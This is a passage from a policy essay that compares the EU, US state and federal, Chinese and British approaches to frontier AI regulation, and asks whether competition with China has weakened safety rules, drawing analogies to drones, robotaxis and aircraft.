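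Siegmann and Anderljung follow Bradford's reasoning, including the condition that a second version be expensive. They call the most expensive case "early forking", where a developer has to change something basic at the start and then maintain two systems. They expected the Brussels effect mostly for "high-risk" uses, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the European AI market. They also thought the EU AI Act might be amended to cover general-purpose models.

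Lawmakers did add general-purpose models, and the duties on their developers began to apply in August 2025. But the high-risk rules, where the forecast was most confident, have slipped from their original date of August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late and partly to ease the burden on companies. A rule that companies do not yet have to follow cannot change what they sell abroad, so this part of the forecast is still untested.

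The distinction between one design and two also applies to frontier models. A developer that tests a model for biological risks to satisfy European rules has tested the same model it sells in Brazil. A label on AI-generated images, however, is a software setting, like DJI's geofence, and can differ by country. European rules about testing and documentation should therefore spread more easily than rules about what users see.

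OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes safety testing. This fits the forecast, but OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before Europe finished the Act. Meta refused to sign. Like the manufacturer that leaves a strict country, it had withheld a set of models from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation there.

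American states have since passed their own laws for frontier developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), shortens the deadline to 72 hours for developers with revenue above $500 million. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

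The California, New York and Illinois laws resemble the European code, but it is hard to say that Europe caused them. California acted after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The states' influence on each other is clearer, and it led to both weaker and stricter rules. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. Illinois then went further than both states.

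### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to stop states from writing such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

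Congress kept trying to preempt state AI laws in 2026, but for a shorter period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combined audits and incident reports with uniform national standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports Obernolte's claim that the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI.

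Foreign competition is a weak explanation for these attempts. A company that operates in fifty states would prefer one rulebook whatever China does, just as Nuro would want fewer equipment rules. Anthropic did warn the White House in a 2025 submission that American developers might have to move overseas, but it cited a shortage of energy as the reason.

### What China requires

In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the Biden administration's AI order had hamstrung American companies and that China would obviously not do the same. He was wrong about China. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and follow "core socialist values". Abiri reports that Baidu held back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. By March 2025, 346 services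 had registered.

China's AI rules are strict about different things from the rules Americans are debating. They were written largely to control what chatbots tell the public, and they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese service could pass its assessment on political content without anyone checking whether it could help make a weapon. American officials could therefore fairly argue that China does less about catastrophic risk, but not that it does not regulate AI.

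China has also loosened its rules. Its 2023 draft would have required a licence before any launch and held companies to a standard of accuracy they could not meet, but the final version, published that July, dropped both. Abiri, following other scholars, says Beijing did this to support its industry, while acknowledging that outsiders have to infer motives from published texts. President Biden signed the order that Trump later repealed three months after the final version came out. China was therefore easing a draft while America was adding rules, so the two governments were not loosening in response to each other.

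### The order of June 2026

The best evidence that competition weakened an American AI rule comes from an executive order on giving the government early access to new models. A draft in May 2026 allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* quotes his explanation that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days.

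Trump gave the reason while stopping a specific text, so it is much better evidence than a speech about the Moon landing. But the companies had asked for a shorter period for their own reasons. As with robotaxis, the President was protecting a lead. No Chinese approval or looser Chinese rule had prompted the change, since China already required assessments before launch.

Shortening the evaluation period from the draft's 90 days to 30 reduced the evidence the government could obtain, because evaluators can run fewer tests and have less time to follow up strange results. But the executive order still added scrutiny. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* describes it as a break with the earlier hands-off approach. The shorter period is best described as regulatory chill, because the government raised its standard by less than its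 draft proposed.

A demonstration of what a model could do prompted the government to act. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) explains the order as an attempt to strengthen American cyber defences after models such as Anthropic's Mythos exposed serious vulnerabilities. Car regulators mostly tightened rules after somebody got hurt, whereas with AI, a capability that worried the security agencies prompted action before a disaster.

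The order is voluntary. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause that disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In practice, oversight may have become stricter than the order's text requires. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

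### Pledges, bills and a proposed compact

In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It included independent audits and protections against models accessing systems they were not meant to reach, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

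The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own minimum, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had met a standard that was too low. The UN's driving rules have a similar weakness, but under them an official at least decides whether to approve the car.

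Congress had passed none of its frontier AI bills by 4 December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's opposition to regulation that same week. The three main proposals have since become stronger:

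| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or outside use |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
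| Overrides stronger state laws? | No | No | No |

The last row reverses the June position, a change Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, the kind of rule that most directly reduces a national lead. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The act was the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

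If Congress passed either of the two stricter proposals, the United States would have tougher rules than the EU for approving frontier models. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to legislate more strictly than the EU, which was a sensible forecast at the time and has been right so far.

Abiri notes that British ministers delayed a comprehensive AI bill because they worried that prescriptive rules would scare off investment, which is fairly direct evidence of regulatory chill. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, and that Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham wants international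 principles to come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The order of events resembles that of the European energy tax Neumayer described, which also waited for other rich countries to act. Waiting is reasonable when one country's rules alone would do little to protect its residents, but Britain could require incident reports now without losing much. The compact also needs Washington and Beijing. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

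### How far the comparison holds

The three histories are a good guide to investigating claims that foreign competition is weakening AI safety rules. For drones and robotaxis, the drafts and petitions usually predated the foreign rival that officials later cited, and the campaign to override state AI laws looks similar. The histories also suggest where to look for weaker standards. Lighter crash reporting weakened American robotaxi rules more than allowing cars without brake pedals did. For AI, the equivalent changes would be fewer days of testing, auditors who cannot see the model, and incident reports that stay secret.

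A large market can also set strict rules without driving companies away for long. Uber pulled its self-driving cars out of California over a $150 permit and was back within months. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, a year after California's frontier AI law took effect.

The comparison gives much less support to the hope that frontier AI standards will stay intact. Strict countries could protect their residents from unsafe cars and aircraft, but they can't fully protect them from AI models that cross borders or run on anyone's computer. The stakes are also higher, because some officials believe AI would decide a war, which no government believed of early air taxis. Standards loosened only modestly in the three industries, but the stakes there were modest too, so this is weak evidence about an industry where governments think their survival is at stake.

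The best reason to reject the comparison altogether is that countries can recover from the failures of all three machines. Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests after one death. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after 346 deaths, and Boeing then fixed the aircraft. Accidents caused much of the recovery in safety standards, which was possible because each was small compared with the society that learned from it. If the worst failure of a frontier model killed a million people, or left nobody able to switch the system off, the correction would come too late.

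Defenders of the comparison can reply that most harm from AI will probably be ordinary, such as fraud, bad medical advice and routine cyberattacks, and that governments can learn from it in the usual way. They can also point out that the US government asked for early access to models before any catastrophe. That reply works well for everyday harms, but to prevent a rare disaster, regulators have to set the right standard before the first failure. Air-taxi regulators also try to do this, but they can draw on decades of helicopter and airliner accidents, and AI regulators have no such record.
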